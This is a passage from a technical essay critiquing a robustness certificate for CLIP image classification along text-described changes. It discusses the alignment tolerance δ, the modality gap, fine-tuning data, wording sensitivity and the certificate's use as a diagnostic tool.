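The certificate uses a text to stand for something visible, so it depends on how well CLIP aligns the two. Yang and colleagues allow for errors with a number δ, chosen so that the embeddings of any matching image and text are at most δ apart. They then require the label to stay the same for every embedding within δ of the path. This holds at angle φ if the leading label $c$ satisfies

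$$m(\varphi)>\delta\,\|u_c-u_{c'}\|$$

against every other label $c'$. The right-hand side is a tolerance that the lead must exceed.

In the gyoza example, a tolerance of 0.006 leaves the label uncertain at angles from 41.5 to 55.5 degrees, where the lead is between −0.006 and 0.006. If the texts for "gyoza" and "samosa" have a cosine similarity of 0.9, they are 0.447 apart, and a tolerance of 0.006 corresponds to a δ of only 0.013. At a δ of 0.09, the tolerance exceeds the starting lead of 0.04, so even the original photograph has no guaranteed label.

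There is also a limit that applies to every picture and every set of labels. Yang and colleagues do not mention it, but it follows from their definitions and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which states that a dot product is never larger than the product of the two lengths:

$$m(\varphi)=\gamma(\varphi)\cdot(u_c-u_{c'})\;\le\;\|\gamma(\varphi)\|\,\|u_c-u_{c'}\|=\|u_c-u_{c'}\|$$

If δ is 1 or more, the lead cannot exceed the tolerance, and the method certifies nothing. For embeddings of length 1, the squared distance is $2-2\cos(z,u)$, so a distance of 1 corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.5. The guarantee therefore requires every matching image and text to have a cosine similarity above 0.5.

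CLIP's similarities are usually much lower. *Modest-Align* (2025) measured four collections of captioned images, and the highest average was about 0.305, on COCO, a standard set of everyday photographs. *Moonworks Lunara Aesthetic Dataset* (2026) reports an average of 0.317 for another version of CLIP, with a standard deviation of 0.025, so a pair at 0.5 would be about seven standard deviations above the average. These averages correspond to distances of 1.18 and 1.17. δ would have to be larger still, because it must cover the worst matching pair.

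Yang and colleagues tried a range of values for δ instead of estimating it from real pairs, and reported how much of the path remained certified. That share fell as δ grew. Wherever it was above zero, δ must have been below 1, and so below the distance between typical matching pairs.

Within the certified parts, sampled embeddings near the path almost always received the predicted label. The theorem already guarantees this, so the result tests the software more than the assumptions. The label usually stayed the same outside the certified parts too, and Yang and colleagues conclude that the bound is conservative but reliable. But real misalignment is not random, and if they sampled in random directions, most samples would hardly have affected the lead. In 512 dimensions, the size of this CLIP version's embeddings, a random step typically changes the lead by about a twenty-third as much as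 a worst-case step.

### The modality gap

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) named this systematic misalignment the modality gap in *Mind the Gap*. They found that CLIP places images and texts in two separate regions of the sphere, with centres 0.82 apart. Part of the gap exists before training, because a neural network with random weights maps all its inputs into a narrow cone and CLIP's two networks have different cones. Training then preserves the separation.

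CLIP works well despite the gap because it only needs the right label's text to be more similar to the image than the other labels' texts are. Grassucci, Cicchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics*, make this point about image search, where a caption with a similarity of 0.3 is as good as one with 0.9 if all its rivals score lower. They also cite an earlier proof that the gap is a constant shift at right angles to the directions that carry meaning, which would not change any label's lead. Yang and colleagues' bound, however, treats the whole gap as if it could push the embedding towards the most damaging rival label, so a δ above 1 does not mean that CLIP's labels are unstable.

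They leave a correction for the gap to future work, and the obvious corrections have drawbacks. Moving all image embeddings towards the texts would change the classifier, so the certificate would apply to the altered version. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) describes two attempts to narrow the gap after training that could lower performance. *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026) explains that this happens because bringing images and texts closer on average can change the order of the scores. Bringing the centres of the image and text embeddings together would not be enough anyway. In the models that *CLIPPO* (2022) examined, matching pairs remained more than 0.5 apart on average even when the centres were less than 0.1 apart.

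Further training can bring the pairs themselves closer. In *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026) fine-tuned the same CLIP design that Yang and colleagues used. They trained the model to also distinguish images from other images and texts from other texts, so moving images and texts apart does not reduce the training loss. They also tried a high temperature, a setting that makes training less sensitive to small differences between scores.

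| Fine-tuning | Measure for matching pairs | Distance if the measure is squared | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.38 | 1.17 | 51.9% |
| 1% mixed comparisons | 0.83 | 0.91 | 54.0% |
| 50% mixed comparisons | 0.48 | 0.69 | 46.3% |
| High temperature | 0.16 | 0.40 | 15.5% |

Mager and colleagues define the measure as a distance, but a distance of 1.38 would mean a cosine similarity of only 0.05. If 1.38 is instead a squared distance, the similarity is 0.31, which is in line with the other figures. Either way, the average pair is more than 1 apart after standard fine-tuning.

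A small share of mixed comparisons brought the average below 1 and improved accuracy. Larger reductions lowered accuracy, to less than a third of its original level in the last row. These distances show only that the limit of 1 is not permanent. They do not show how much of a path a retrained model could certify, because its labels' leads would also change.

### Real pictures and the certified path

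A more generous reading of δ is the distance between the path and the embeddings of real pictures of triangular gyoza. This avoids the modality gap, because image embeddings are much more similar to each other than to text embeddings. In the gyoza example, the real pictures nearest to the end of the path had cosine similarities of 0.91 and 0.92 with it. These are high compared with the average of 0.47 that Liang and colleagues found between arbitrary CLIP image embeddings. But they still correspond to a distance of about 0.4, more than four times the 0.09 at which the worked example loses its guarantee.

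The path is short by comparison. If a photograph's embedding has a similarity of about 0.3 with both texts, its projection onto their plane has a length $r$ of roughly 0.3. A rotation of 60 degrees then moves the embedding by $2r\sin 30^\circ$, or about 0.3, and leaves the remaining nine tenths of its squared length fixed. With these numbers, the path ends closer to the original photograph than to the nearest real pictures of the described change.

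The fixed part is unrealistic too. A cook who folds the dough differently also changes its shadows and how much filling is visible, and the plate will differ in another photograph. Yang and colleagues' certificate covers these differences only if δ is large enough to include them.

There may also be no picture whose embedding lies exactly on the path. In *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings*, Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026) separated the features that CLIP-style models use for both images and texts from those used for only one. Edits to embeddings produced realistic results when they used only the shared features. They also report that removing the unshared features closed the gap without harming performance. Yang and colleagues rotate the embedding in a plane defined by complete text embeddings, which include features found only in text. Removing those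 features might improve both the path and the value of δ, but nobody has yet combined this approach with the certificate.

The certificate adds little for a picture that already exists, because anyone with a photograph of adobo beside a Brazilian flag can run CLIP on it and see the label it assigns. A guarantee would be valuable for all the flag pictures that nobody has taken, and for those it depends on δ.

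The method also needs a fixed list of labels ranked by cosine similarity. Yang and colleagues suggest the method could help analyse image search, object detection and other systems that reuse CLIP's scores. The formula for the lead does not apply to models that generate free text, such as GPT-5 or Qwen3-VL, even those that use CLIP as their vision encoder.

### Descriptions of things the model barely knows

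All of this assumes that CLIP's text encoder represents the description correctly. If the user writes "triangular gyoza", the certified change is the one the encoder associates with those words, which may differ from what the user meant. *From What to How* (2025) found more than 220 cases in which CLIP's confident predictions were based on something other than the intended class. Recurring causes included words with two meanings, such as "crane", and compound names such as "Egyptian cat", which is a breed. CLIP also makes little use of word order when it matches images with texts, as the title of *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) indicates. It may therefore barely distinguish "round gyoza on a triangular plate" from "triangular gyoza on a round plate".

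This is a particular problem for cultural items. If a model has hardly ever seen the name of a regional style of embroidery, its embeddings for "a photo of a blouse" and "a photo of a blouse with" that embroidery may be nearly identical, perhaps with a cosine similarity of 0.99. The angle between them is then 8 degrees, and with $r=0.3$ that rotation moves the photograph's embedding by only 0.04. The label will almost certainly stay the same, and the method will report complete stability because the model has not learned what the words mean. A certificate for a wrong answer still applies to the stated change, but this one does not, because the rotation does not represent the embroidery.

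Supplying a photograph of the embroidery would not solve this. In the image-specified version, the photograph determines only where the path ends, and the two texts still define the plane.

Yang and colleagues offer several kinds of evidence that texts are good enough substitutes for visible qualities. They took 20 pairs of classes from each of four datasets and found that a single direction in the embedding space could separate the pictures of each pair. However, they computed that direction from the average embeddings of images, so the test does not show that a text would give the same direction. They also used CLIP to rank prompts by their similarity to a picture and by their similarity to the prompt that best matched it. In every group of prompts, the two rankings agreed almost perfectly for some pictures, but they acknowledge that how well texts substitute for visible qualities varies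 between concepts and pictures.

They also tested different wordings. Synonyms and new sentence templates produced similar embeddings, while alternative names for the object, such as "Carassius cuvieri" for "goldfish", produced more varied ones. They conclude that the method is robust to small changes of wording. But *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025), which measured changes in search results instead of embeddings, found that paraphrases often reordered the results and that even punctuation and capital letters could have disproportionate effects.

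These findings are compatible, because two wordings with a high cosine similarity can still be far enough apart to matter. A similarity of 0.95 corresponds to an angle of 18 degrees. If "gyoza" and "triangular gyoza" are only 26 degrees apart, replacing "triangular" with a synonym that moves the embedding 18 degrees could produce a quite different plane. Cultural descriptions are likely to be among the less stable ones, because dishes and garments often have several names and spellings.

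### Use as a diagnostic tool

Yang and colleagues answer part of this criticism in their discussion. They describe the certificate as a diagnostic tool as well as a guarantee, because it shows which described changes bring a picture close to another label, and which label. They also argue that δ makes the dependence on alignment explicit. They admit that the bound becomes conservative when the modality gap is large, but this understates the problem, because the bound certifies nothing at CLIP's usual similarities. Since the alignment assumption is explicit, though, a user can at least check it.

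The diagnostic use is more convincing because it does not require δ to be small. The switch to "samosa" at 77% is a reason to photograph triangular gyoza and check how CLIP classifies them. Similarly, someone could start from a plain photograph of adobo, compute the path towards "adobo with a Brazilian flag", and check whether the label changes to a Brazilian dish. Researchers could test such predictions against the pasted flags in ConfusedTourist. Yang and colleagues did not test flags. Their closest test changed the background in generated food pictures, where the text-specified version scored 6.2% and ExactLine 10.7%.

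A diagnosis made with the model's own embeddings can still miss a confusion that doesn't show up in them, as with the embroidered blouse. Someone who knows the garment would have to look at real pictures from along the path and judge whether they show the intended change.

The new paper shares three authors with the 2025 position paper by Cullen and colleagues, and gives a similar warning about its own certificates. It recommends using them to complement application-specific testing, and says not to treat them as guarantees against arbitrary real-world changes or for safety-critical use.
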